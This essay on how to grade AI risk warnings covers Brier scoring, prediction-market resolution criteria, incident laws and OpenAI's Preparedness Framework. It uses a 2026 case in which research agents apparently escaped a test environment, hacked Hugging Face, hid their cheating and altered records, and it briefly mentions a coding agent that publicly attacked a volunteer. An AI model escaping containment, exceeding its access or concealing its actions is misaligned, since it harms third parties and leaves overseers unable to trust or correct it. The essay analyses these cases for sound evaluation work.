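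The documents did a poor job of distinguishing events that happened, which had an average inferred probability of 74 percent, from events that didn't, which had an average of 52 percent. Their *calibration* was much better. Forecasts are well calibrated if about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. On average, these documents were off by 11 percentage points. Of the 51 events that readers put at about 90 percent, 41 happened.

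Lehner and colleagues put more trust in the calibration result. People who write short forecasting documents leave out the obvious and mostly discuss things they think will happen, so nearly all their probabilities fall in a narrow band, and even a perfect forecaster would look bad at telling which of those events will happen. The method is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because calibration takes dozens of forecasts to measure, and people who warn of extinction usually make one. A single warning can only get a single error score, which Lehner and colleagues considered the least informative kind of result.

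They also checked whether hindsight had affected the readers, who read most of the documents years after the events. They had readers infer probabilities from three newer documents at the start of the forecast period, when nobody knew the outcomes. If hindsight had pushed the numbers towards what happened, the older documents should have looked more accurate. They looked slightly worse, with an average error of 0.38 against 0.31 for the comparable newer documents. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the two sets covered different years and the newer set included 14 easy cases, events in Sudan that readers put at under 10 percent on average and that didn't happen. The readers were also probably less familiar with any of these outcomes than anyone grading a warning about AI today would be with the Hugging Face break-in.

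### Whose forecast are the readers reporting?

A more serious objection is that readers may be reporting their own opinions. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, had five readers infer probabilities from US intelligence reports, then compared these with an internal market in which analysts bet on the same questions. The market was more accurate. The readers had given their own forecasts before opening each report, which allowed the psychologist David Mandel to check how much their opinions had influenced the probabilities they inferred.

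Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found a correlation of 0.52 between what the readers believed and what they then took the reports to mean. Some correlation is expected, since a reader and a report's author both know something about the world and should often agree. Shared knowledge doesn't explain as easily why the reports seemed more accurate when better forecasters interpreted them, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. The readers had answered different numbers of questions, so some may have had an easier set. But if they had only been extracting what the reports conveyed, their own skill shouldn't have mattered much.

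Mandel suspects that when a text gave no clear answer, readers used the number they already had in mind. A reader who expects an AI catastrophe may take "AI could kill us all" as a firm forecast because that forecast seems obviously right to them, while a sceptic may take it as just as firm because a firm forecast is easier to mark wrong later.

### When the outcome is unclear

This difficulty disappears when forecasters record their own probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a Canadian government unit whose analysts wrote a probability next to each forecast in the internal versions of their reports. The forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011, were very good. Of the 1,514 in the main analysis, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent, and the mean Brier score was 0.074, where always saying 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

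Even though this office was trying to be specific, about a third of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts in its reports could not be scored. About 16 percent had no number, because the analysts had used words like "could" and "might", which they considered too imprecise to translate into one. Of the rest, about 20 percent had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was loose and the evidence mixed. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study, could score only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts expressed in words.

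Leaving out the unclear cases might have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes also calculated the score with those cases included. They set the outcome at 0.75 where the event had partly happened, 0.25 where it had mostly not happened, and 0.5 where nobody could tell. The mean score rose to 0.090. In a similar check, they treated every "could" and "might" as 50 percent and got 0.097. Both are still very good scores, so the conclusion about these analysts doesn't depend on the exclusions.

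### A cruder way to score pundits

Five students at Hamilton College in New York used a simpler method. In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues sampled columns and Sunday talk shows from the 16 months around the 2008 US election and picked out the testable predictions. They found 472 predictions by 26 people, according to Hamilton College's 2011 article *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*.

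The students built a dictionary that rated each predictive phrase from 1 (it cannot happen) to 5 (it will happen), with 3 counting as a hedge. A pundit gained a point for leaning the right way, lost a point for leaning the wrong way, and got zero for a hedge. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. The economist Paul Krugman ranked first, with 15 right, one wrong and one hedged, for a score of (15 − 1) ÷ 17 × 10 = 8.2.

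With this system, graders don't have to decide whether "likely" means 60 or 80 percent, and pundits can't improve their scores by hedging. But predictions using "will" and "probably" are scored the same, so forecasters have no reason to be honest about how confident they are.

Sources also disagree on the headline result. Hamilton College announced that nine of the 26 could predict better than a coin flip, but the students' executive summary, quoted in Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives*, gives six. Six is correct, because three of the nine people who scored above 5 and landed in the top category had records that luck could explain. One of those three had made only six predictions and got four right.

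Many of the predictions were easy, so beating a coin flip shows little skill. Donaldson and colleagues admit that several of their top scorers made easy predictions. The columnist Maureen Dowd got credit for predicting "a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time".

These methods can give the same sentence quite different grades. Suppose someone had made their own forecast that AI "could kill us all", the belief Coxon attributes to AI developers. Regardless of the outcome, the Hamilton students would have called "could" a hedge and given the forecast zero points, while the Canadian check would have treated it as a 50 percent forecast and scored it 0.25. With inferred probabilities, the score would have depended on the readers. Amodei's "unless" is also a problem for all three methods. Lehner's group and the Canadian study left out conditional forecasts, and the students dropped them when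 the condition wasn't met.

### Partial credit

Many graders prefer to give predictions that nearly came true a middle grade, rather than count them as hits or misses. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has published predictions for the coming year since 2018 and grades the previous year's set in each new edition. Through 2026 it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 percent if only hits count, and 57 percent if partials get half credit.

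A partial means the prediction pointed the right way but failed on a specific condition. The event was the wrong size, the wrong company did it, or a number came close to the threshold without crossing it. There is no reason all of these should earn exactly half credit. If the partials had earned full credit, the total would have been 67 percent. The predictions made in 2025 had two hits, five partials and three misses, so their score could be anything from 20 to 70 percent depending on how much credit a partial earns.

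The authors grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion". They print the original wording and a reason for each verdict, so anyone can regrade them. A prediction that comes true on a smaller scale than stated can earn half credit, but one that comes true late earns nothing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked it a miss a year later, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

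That second rule is hard to defend for a warning of catastrophe. Someone who predicted that rogue AI agents would kill millions of people could claim half a point for the Hugging Face break-in, as the right event at the wrong size, even though the millions of deaths did not happen. It would be fairer to grade the parts of the prediction separately. The agents did act against their makers' wishes, but the predicted harm did not occur. Readers could then see that the warning did well on the first part, and the grader would not have to decide how much partial credit a break-in deserves.

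### Difficulty

A hit rate also leaves out how surprising the predictions were. Someone who predicts every January that hackers will use AI that year will have a perfect hit rate.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) deals with this by giving each prediction two grades. It reviews an essay from 2021 in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the authors of *AI 2027*, imagined how AI would develop year by year. The reviewer picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marked each for correctness, from 0 (clearly wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (clearly right). By the yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were in between and 7 were wrong. (The review's own summary row has 8 and 6, which is an adding mistake.)

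The other grade was for difficulty:

| Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Already generally known |
| 2 | The consensus among experts |
| 3 | Speculative, but in line with the trend |
| 4 | Above the trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

Every prediction the reviewer marked as clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo had missed on speculative claims, not on things experts already agreed about. The reviewer was most impressed by claims such as a 2021 estimate of how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use.

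The reviewer multiplied the two grades to get an overall score, which rewards outlandish claims. A near miss at difficulty 5 earns five points, while a correct prediction at difficulty 2 earns only four. A wrong prediction earns zero at any difficulty. A wild guess with a one-in-four chance of being right is therefore worth 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points for predicting something everyone knew.

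The difficulty grades are also open to hindsight bias. The reviewer spent about an hour on the whole set, relied mostly on intuition, and knew the outcomes and the author. The reviewer also changed several grades after Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, saw the first set. The grades may still be right, but a sceptic would want a second opinion.

It is safer to measure a prediction's difficulty by what other people predicted at the time. The two imaginary forecasters gave an AI break-in in 2026 chances of 10 and 60 percent, and scored 0.81 and 0.16. If most informed people in January had also said 10 percent, the second forecaster would have beaten them by 0.65. If they had said 60 percent, the second forecaster would have had no advantage over them. This comparison is only possible if someone recorded the other forecasts.

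### Scoring a range of probabilities

When readers disagree about what a word means, averaging their numbers hides the disagreement. The alternative is to score the whole range. Suppose that readers put "inevitable" anywhere from 60 to 98 percent, and that the grader has supplied a definition and a deadline. The Brier scores at the two ends are:

| Reading of "inevitable" | The event happened | It did not happen |
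|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 98 percent | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

The forecast scores well on either reading if the event happened, but anywhere from mediocre to terrible if it didn't. Speakers who called an event "inevitable" have good reason to say they meant it figuratively if it didn't happen, and can say they meant it literally if it did. Publishing the scores at both ends of the range makes it harder to switch readings unnoticed.

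The outcome can be uncertain too. Imagine ten judges who don't know what anyone predicted. Four of them decide that the event happened and six that it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent would score 0.04 if the four are right and 0.64 if the six are, so a grader can weight the two by the votes:

$$0.4 \times 0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.64 = 0.40$$

Mandel and Barnes handled their unclear cases differently. They treated the outcome itself as a fraction, which here would give (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16. The two methods look similar but the second is far more lenient. In general, if a share *w* of the judges say the event happened and the forecast was *p*, then

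$$w(1-p)^2 + (1-w)p^2 = (p-w)^2 + w(1-w)$$

The left side is the score weighted by votes. The first term on the right is the score with a fractional outcome, and the last term is the difference between the two scores, which is largest when the judges split evenly.

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so it can affect the order in which two people finish only if they predicted different events. With a fractional outcome of one half, no forecast can score worse than 0.25, so people can protect themselves from bad scores by wording every prediction loosely enough to split the judges evenly. Weighting by votes removes that protection. Under that method, the Canadian forecasts would have had a mean score of roughly 0.13 or 0.14 instead of 0.090, which is still much better than always saying 50 percent.

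### Why no formula does this perfectly

It would be convenient to have a rule that took in a range, such as "50 to 70 percent", and produced one fair score. The obvious candidates all fail. If the grader uses whichever end of the range did better, everyone should say "0 to 100 percent" and get a perfect score every time. If the grader averages the scores at both ends, the result is

$$(m - o)^2 + h^2$$

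where *m* is the middle of the range, *h* is half its width and *o* is the outcome. The second term is a penalty for width that applies whatever happens. A forecaster who really believes "50 to 70 percent" would always do better by saying "60 percent" and keeping quiet about the doubt.

Mathematicians have proved that no rule for scoring probability ranges can meet three fairly natural conditions at once. The score must be a single number that depends only on the stated range and the outcome. A tiny change in the forecast must not make the score jump. Forecasters must expect a better score from reporting their true range than from reporting anything else. The Brier score meets all three conditions for single probabilities.

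Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the difficulty to indecision. For each possible answer, someone who believes "50 to 70 percent" has a set of expected scores, one for every probability in that range. One answer may look better at 50 percent and another at 70, in which case the forecaster's beliefs don't determine which to prefer.

Singh and colleagues get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. That person might act on the average of the range or plan for the worst case, and tells the forecaster in advance how likely each approach is. A random draw then decides which approach determines the score. Because the forecaster doesn't know which one it will be, the safest course is to report the whole range honestly. Singh and colleagues prove that a score built this way rewards the truth. The earlier results don't apply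 to it because they didn't allow for a random draw or for communication between the user and the forecaster.

The conversation has to happen before the outcome, so this can't help score a warning that someone has already posted online. Hubinger posted his ">10%" publicly on X, with no agreement about how anyone would use it. The best a grader can do in 2036 is publish the scores at both ends of the range.

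### Language models as graders

Human graders are slow, and there are far more warnings than people willing to grade them. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* includes a trial of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, on the same essay. The model was reasonably good at finding predictions. The reviewer accepted 23 of the 29 it listed, and it found two the reviewer had overlooked. But it also ran separate predictions together and made up dates. It missed passages, including Kokotajlo's forecast that 2024 would bring no "obvious alignment warning shots or fire alarms", which is the kind of sentence a grader of AI warnings would look for.

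The model's verdicts were poor, differing from the reviewer's by an average of 0.75 on a correctness scale from 0 to 2. Many of the disagreements arose because the model couldn't search the web, but it also gave a verdict on a prediction about 2030, which couldn't be judged yet. Current models are much stronger and can look things up, so these figures are weak evidence of how well one would do now, but the same kinds of error are still worth checking for.

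A model's knowledge of the outcome can also distort its grading. A grader needs to know the outcome to decide whether the predicted event happened, but should not know it when inferring what the warning meant at the time it was written. A model trained on news from after July 2026 has the same problem with that second task as a person who read the news. Telling the model to ignore the break-in may work no better than telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcomes they had learned.

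An older model has an advantage over people if its training data ended before July 2026 and its web access is switched off, because it could put a number on a warning from 2024 without knowing about the break-in. It may still recognise a famous author from the wording, and it brings whatever opinions about AI it picked up in training, so its numbers need the same checks as a human reader's.

### A grading procedure

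The following procedure for grading past warnings about AI combines the better parts of these methods.

1. Collect the warnings before deciding which to grade. The organisers pick the sources and the period, then take every prediction they find or a random sample, as the Hamilton students did with newspaper columns. Anyone who works from memory after July 2026 will mostly recall the warnings that resemble the break-in.

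2. Give the reading and the judging to different people. Readers see each warning and write down the event, the deadline and the probability they think it conveys. Judges see only a list of events, mixed with some that nobody predicted, and decide which of them happened.

3. Hide the author from both groups. Some quotations are too well known for this to work, so graders should say when they recognise one.

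4. Recruit graders with opposed views, in equal numbers, and have them record their own forecasts first. If those who expect catastrophe infer much higher or lower numbers than those who don't, the numbers reflect the graders' opinions as well as the text.

5. Publish the disagreement. Each warning should come with the range of inferred probabilities, the split among the judges and the scores at both ends. A warning that scores well on every reading has earned more credit than one that scores well only on average.

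6. Allow the verdict "not gradable", and count how often it comes up. Lehner's readers could decline to give a number, and graders of AI warnings will need to do so more often. Most would probably decline to grade "a serious AI incident is inevitable", since any deadline would be their own invention. If fifteen of a speaker's twenty warnings turn out this way, that belongs in the record next to the score for the other five.

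## How do written resolution criteria handle a borderline incident?

Forecasting sites such as Manifold and Metaculus avoid much of this guesswork by writing the rules first. Each question comes with *resolution criteria*, which set out what has to happen, by when, and who decides. Laws on AI incidents and AI companies' safety policies similarly specify in advance what will oblige a company to report something or stop work. A partial incident is hard to judge under any of these rules because it tends to fall between the examples their writers had in mind.

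### Three markets on Manifold

The Manifold market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* covers a single event that an AI directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths equal $1 billion. In July 2025, traders put the chance of such an event by the end of 2026 at 34 percent.

Neither of the 2026 cases comes near that size, so the answer for both is no. But the wording still has gaps. One example of a qualifying event is an AI-led cyberattack that causes a "significant leak", with no amount given, so a trader who had bet on yes could argue that the July incident qualifies. The argument is weak, because the examples presumably have to meet the $1 billion rule too, and OpenAI described the stolen data as limited. Another example is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves.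 That would almost certainly take 100 separate conversations, yet under the criteria, damage from several incidents can't be added together.

The author defined more carefully how much of the work the AI has to do. If a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, the event counts. If the AI is only a research assistant, it doesn't. In the comments on Manifold, the author considers terrorists who build a bomb with ChatGPT's help, and would say yes if ChatGPT invented a much more powerful kind of bomb, but no if the terrorists could have followed a manual. If the AI's role in a campaign of AI-made libel is somewhere between tool and leader, the question resolves N/A under the criteria, which cancels the bets. In the comments, the author hopes to settle on yes or no instead, with 50 percent as a possible fallback.

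The amount of damage matters much less in Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* The answer is yes if a leading AI model that nobody trained to cause harm "causes or attempts to cause significant harm" and the public finds out. The author reads "attempts" liberally, so a chatbot that began advising people not to install security updates would count, even without any plan behind the advice.

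The July incident seems to fit. The agents ran code on another company's servers, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. But the market excludes a somewhat similar case, in which a graduate student deliberately trains an AI to break out of toy sandboxes (isolated test environments) and it then breaks out of a real one. The question is about harmful goals that arise spontaneously, so an AI that is merely more capable than intended doesn't qualify. The July agents were trying to get a better score on a hacking test, which is not a harmful goal in itself, but OpenAI called their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Resolving the market Yes still seems better, though a trader who lost money as a result would have grounds to complain. The ship case is simpler because the criteria exclude occasional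 "dumb advice" from a chatbot.

An AI wrote the criteria for Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident…*, a market on whether such an incident would cause more than $100 million in damage in 2026. The market stood at 25 percent that May. The criteria define loss of control broadly enough that the July incident easily qualifies, but damage of more than $100 million has not been established. The rebuilt machines and delayed training runs may have been expensive, but it isn't clear that the cost of a delay OpenAI chose as a precaution would be "directly attributable" to the agents. The incident also has to be publicly documented by December 31, 2026, so a loss first revealed in a court case next spring would probably come too late. The market names the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, as one of its sources. The database lists the break-in as incident 1604, which helps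 to establish that it happened but not how much it cost.

The two markets on damage differ in which harms count as well as in the amount required, so comparing their prices doesn't show how likely traders think a $100 million disaster is to grow into a $1 billion one. Suppose a terrorist ordered an AI to black out a city and the AI planned the attack itself. The damage would count in the $1 billion market but not in the $100 million market, which excludes misuse by humans. For falls in share prices, the $1 billion market is the stricter one. It excludes a fall in a company's shares after its AI says something embarrassing, while the $100 million market includes "economic harm from market disruptions", and its background notes mention a chatbot's wrong answer that erased $100 billion of shareholder value.

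### Who has to say that AI did it?

Some questions resolve according to what other people have concluded about the cause, so the resolver doesn't have to investigate it. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters in May 2023 whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack. The question closed at the end of 2024 with 84 forecasters and a collective forecast of about 1 percent, and resolved no in January 2025.

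"Widely attributed" makes the grader's job easier, since reading the news takes less expertise than investigating a power cut. But it would also count a blackout that journalists wrongly blamed on AI and exclude an AI attack that the victims kept quiet. The wording can also affect when a question resolves. Hugging Face blamed AI agents on July 16, 2026, but the public learned only on July 21 whose agents they were. A question about attacks "widely attributed to AI" could have resolved on July 16, but one about attacks "widely attributed to OpenAI's models" could not have resolved until July 21.

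Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths…*, a market that runs until the end of 2035, is more explicit about who must assign the blame. It accepts an official report from a government, regulator, court or similar body, or an article in a major news outlet that credibly reports such a finding. The ship story could still have caused a dispute if people had died. CNN is a major outlet, but a grader would have had to decide whether anonymous officials' description of a mistake counted as a "finding".

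A question that demands stronger proof may be impossible to resolve to yes. On Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, a trader objected to the phrase "directly and unambiguously", writing "No way this is going to resolve yes for anything". That is probably an exaggeration, but serious accidents rarely have a single cause. Even with the July incident, a sceptic could blame the badly isolated test environment.

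A demand for confirmation has a similar effect. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…* concerns whether the July agents copied out the weights of any OpenAI model, the numbers needed to run it. The forecast stood at 7 percent in September 2026, with 14 forecasters. That is the chance that the agents stole a model, somebody found out, and the news became public by the end of the year, though many readers will take it as the chance of theft alone. A forecaster who thought theft had a 14 percent chance, and a 50 percent chance of being confirmed in time if it had happened, would also answer 7 percent.

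### Laws that wait for harm

Under most official texts, an event counts only if it causes damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act as they stood in April 2026. SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, sets its threshold for catastrophe at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. Gomez and colleagues read the law as treating even the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if death, injury or property damage follows.

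The exception is a clause on deception. A model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls can count even if it causes no harm. The July incident could fall under this clause because the agents hid their cheating and altered records of what they had done. However, the clause excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and it requires signs of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time, but it had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The company could argue that hiding the evidence is part of hacking. It is therefore unclear whether the incident qualifies.

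New York's RAISE Act began with broader wording. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model acting on its own, in ways no user had requested, as a safety incident if this gave evidence of a higher risk of mass harm. Under that text, there would have been a strong case for counting the July incident. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

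The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The clause on rights comes closest to covering the July incident, since Europeans have a right to the protection of their personal data. Gomez and colleagues consider that clause almost impossible to apply, because a developer would first have to list every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data. The Act also exempts the testing of models before they go on the market. That exemption is hard to apply too, because one of the models in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but OpenAI had never released the one mainly responsible.

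The OECD separates an *incident*, in which AI has led to harm, from a *hazard*, in which it plausibly could. The ship would be a hazard. The July case looks like an incident, because OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in its public monitor, states that the AI's malfunction "directly caused a hacking incident". The monitor's entries have AI-generated summaries, do not represent the OECD's official view, and need checking. A second entry, OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dates the same attack to July 22, more than a week after it ended. Duplicates like these could make a prediction of "at least five incidents" in such a list come true with fewer than five separate incidents.

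### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues also wrote criteria of their own and tried them on real cases. Their flowchart is meant to show which incidents need an international response. It asks the following:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident of a kind that existing rules exclude, such as military use?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers escalation without proof of harm.
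4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems share?

The researchers applied these steps to ten incidents, then changed details to see when the verdict would change. Five incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but less well for harm that builds up. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were producing about 6,700 sexualised images of people every hour without their consent. A single image scored 2 or 3 for severity, and the case qualified for escalation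 only because the fourth criterion let the assessors count the images together.

Escalation on grounds of severity requires level 4. By the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the images nor a case of psychological harm to chatbot users reached that level in any one category. Each scored 3 in several categories, but there is no rule for adding these scores up. The assessors escalated both anyway, so they must have relied partly on their own judgement. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

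The assessors discarded three cases. In the first, Indian police had broken up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody could confirm that AI had helped. The second involved military targeting, which existing rules exclude. In the third, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who went on to carry out a school shooting, and the assessors decided that AI was not among the causes.

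The July break-in came too late for the study, but it would probably count as "escalate" under the third criterion, because OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. There is some doubt because the researchers gave only an "alert" to one of the ten cases, in which a coding agent, apparently on its own initiative, publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. The ship incident deserves at least an "alert" as a near miss that revealed a weakness in how analysts use chatbots, but it would be excluded at the second question as a military matter, which is an odd result for such a dangerous mistake.

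Financial regulators require firms to report some incidents that fall short of catastrophe, but not every incident. An EU regulation on computer failures at financial firms uses several modest thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and costs above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues recommend it as a model because firms can measure all of these. An AI law with similar thresholds would have been far more likely to cover the July incident than one with a $1 billion threshold.

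### Did July cross OpenAI's "Critical" line?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for what a model can do, whether or not it has harmed anyone. For hacking, a model reaches "Critical", the highest level, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal. OpenAI promised that if a model reached this level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

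Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* that several specialists thought the July models had reached this level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading suggested they had, since the agents had worked by themselves over a weekend and chained several previously unknown flaws together. Johnson also gave the best counterargument, which was that "all severity levels" might require flaws that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the agents had found any that serious. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold or reply to Platformer.

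Johnson's doubt applies only to the first condition. The second doesn't mention severity, and the July incident fits it better because nobody had given the agents even a broad goal of attacking Hugging Face. But the framework doesn't define "novel" or "hardened", so whether the condition was met is open to dispute. Hugging Face could be called a hardened target because its staff detected and stopped the attack, but the agents had by then run code on dozens of its servers, which could also be cited as evidence that it wasn't.

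OpenAI had promised in July that its internal advisory group and a board committee would review the incident under the framework. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. It added that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had rated one level lower, at "High", but did not mention the research model that had mainly driven the attack. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described Astra as the first model the company was "designating" as Critical. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the first to "reach" that level. The word "reach" implies that the research model fell short of Critical, while "designating" shows only that OpenAI had not given it that label.

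The framework has no independent judge. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and the board committee oversees the decision, so OpenAI itself decides whether it has to stop work. It may well have decided correctly, but outsiders can't check without seeing the evaluation of the July model.

An earlier dispute about the "High" level was over when safeguards are required. In February 2026 critics complained that OpenAI had not put the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in place for another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, which it said the model had not shown. That phrase appears in the column of OpenAI's framework that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards has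 no such condition. Even if the condition does apply, it no longer helps OpenAI, because the July agents ran a cyberattack for days without direction, which is almost exactly the framework's example of long-range autonomy.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by mid-August. Anyone grading the July incident should still use the April 2025 text, which was in force at the time, even though more capable models may well need new rules.

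### Both incidents under every text

The table applies each wording to both incidents, ignoring which country's law applies and the infrastructure question's expired deadline. "Scope" means a rule that excludes a whole type of activity.

| Text | Hugging Face break-in | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold: $1 billion or 100 deaths | No: size | No: size |
| Manifold: "rogue AI" | Unclear, leaning yes: intent | No: intent |
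| Manifold: over $100 million in 2026 | No so far: size | No: size |
| Manifold: blamed for 1,000 deaths | No: size | No: size |
| dschwarz and will_aldred: infrastructure disaster | No: size | No: size |
| Metaculus: stolen model weights | No so far: attribution | Does not apply |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear: intent (deception during a test) | No: size |
| EU AI Act | Unclear: scope (testing before sale) | No: scope (military) |
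| OECD definitions | Yes: cause | Hazard only: size |
| OpenAI: "Critical" | Unclear: ability | Does not apply |
| Gomez and colleagues: eight criteria | Yes: loss of control | No: scope (military) |

Of the 20 verdicts, 14 are some form of no, ten of them because the incident was too small. This partly reflects the choice of incidents, since neither did much damage. It also shows that a size clause can work well, because people are unlikely to argue for long about whether the July incident cost $1 billion. The unclear answers come from clauses about intent, ability and testing, where people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what the words mean. A size clause would be just as hard to apply after an incident that cost roughly $100 million, because the verdict would then depend on whether to count precautionary delays and falling share prices.

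### How platforms settle disputes

Markets differ in who applies the criteria. The person who wrote the $1 billion market will decide it and has promised not to bet on it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Kalshi, a real-money exchange, has a staff member decide. Polymarket, a rival, leaves the decision to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. They stake coins on their votes, and the losing side forfeits coins to the winners, so each voter wants to vote with the majority. The system relies on voters expecting the majority to choose the true answer, because that is the easiest one to agree on without consulting each other. Voters also have a reason to be truthful because the coin loses value if people stop trusting the votes.

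The best-known dispute was over whether President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had worn a suit. He had vowed not to wear one until the war was over, and traders bet more than $100 million on whether he would. He wore a jacket to the Pope's funeral that might have been part of a suit. Most news organisations didn't call it one, and the voters decided on no. Over the next few months he kept wearing borderline outfits, and journalists began to call them suits. The voters were supposed to follow both their own precedent and the press, which now conflicted, and they switched sides several times before settling on no. A menswear writer said that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

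More voters could not have resolved the dispute over "suit", because everyone had seen the photographs and the disagreement was about what the word meant. "Rogue" and "hardened" could easily lead to the same kind of argument. Astral Codex Ten treats most such cases as honest ambiguity, notes that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month, and favors the idea of having language models write out every edge case in advance. But AI-written criteria don't automatically cover every edge case. The ones for the $100 million market leave it unclear whether a fall in a company's shares counts.

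Questions about AI seem unusually prone to ambiguity. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, guessed that fewer than 5 percent of Polymarket's markets were contentious, but that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold were significantly ambiguous. Pfau counted a question as significantly ambiguous if different readings would move the probability by more than 10 percent. Many questions about AI test scores, for example, don't specify whether the model may search the web. These are one experienced forecaster's guesses about wording, and they don't measure how often questions resolve incorrectly. Most ambiguous questions probably resolve without dispute because nothing borderline happens, but after a partial incident the answer could depend on how the question is read.

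### What to do with a borderline result

The rule for borderline cases affects the forecast long before any incident. Suppose a trader sees a 10 percent chance of a clear disaster, a 20 percent chance of a borderline one, and a 70 percent chance of neither. The fair price for a bet on yes depends on what the author will do with the middle case:

| If the event is borderline | Fair price of "yes" |
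|---|---|
| It counts as no | 10 percent |
| The author cancels all bets (N/A) | 12.5 percent |
| It counts as half a yes | 20 percent |
| It counts as yes | 30 percent |

If borderline cases resolve N/A, only the other 80 percent of cases count, and clear disasters make up 10 of those 80, or 12.5 percent. A reader who sees one market at 10 percent and another at 30 could easily conclude that their traders disagree about AI, when only the markets' rules differ.

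Resolving a question as N/A cancels the bets. This is fair to traders because nobody loses money over an author's vague wording, but it removes partial incidents from the record. N/A is best kept for cases in which nobody can establish the facts, such as what the Chinese ship was carrying. When the facts are known and only the wording is in doubt, an N/A resolution loses useful information.

Resolving to a percentage keeps the incident in the record, but somebody has to choose the number. The $1 billion market's creator considered 50 percent acceptable but anything finer too subjective. The price also becomes an average payout instead of the chance that something will happen, and an average payout is harder to explain to people who don't trade.

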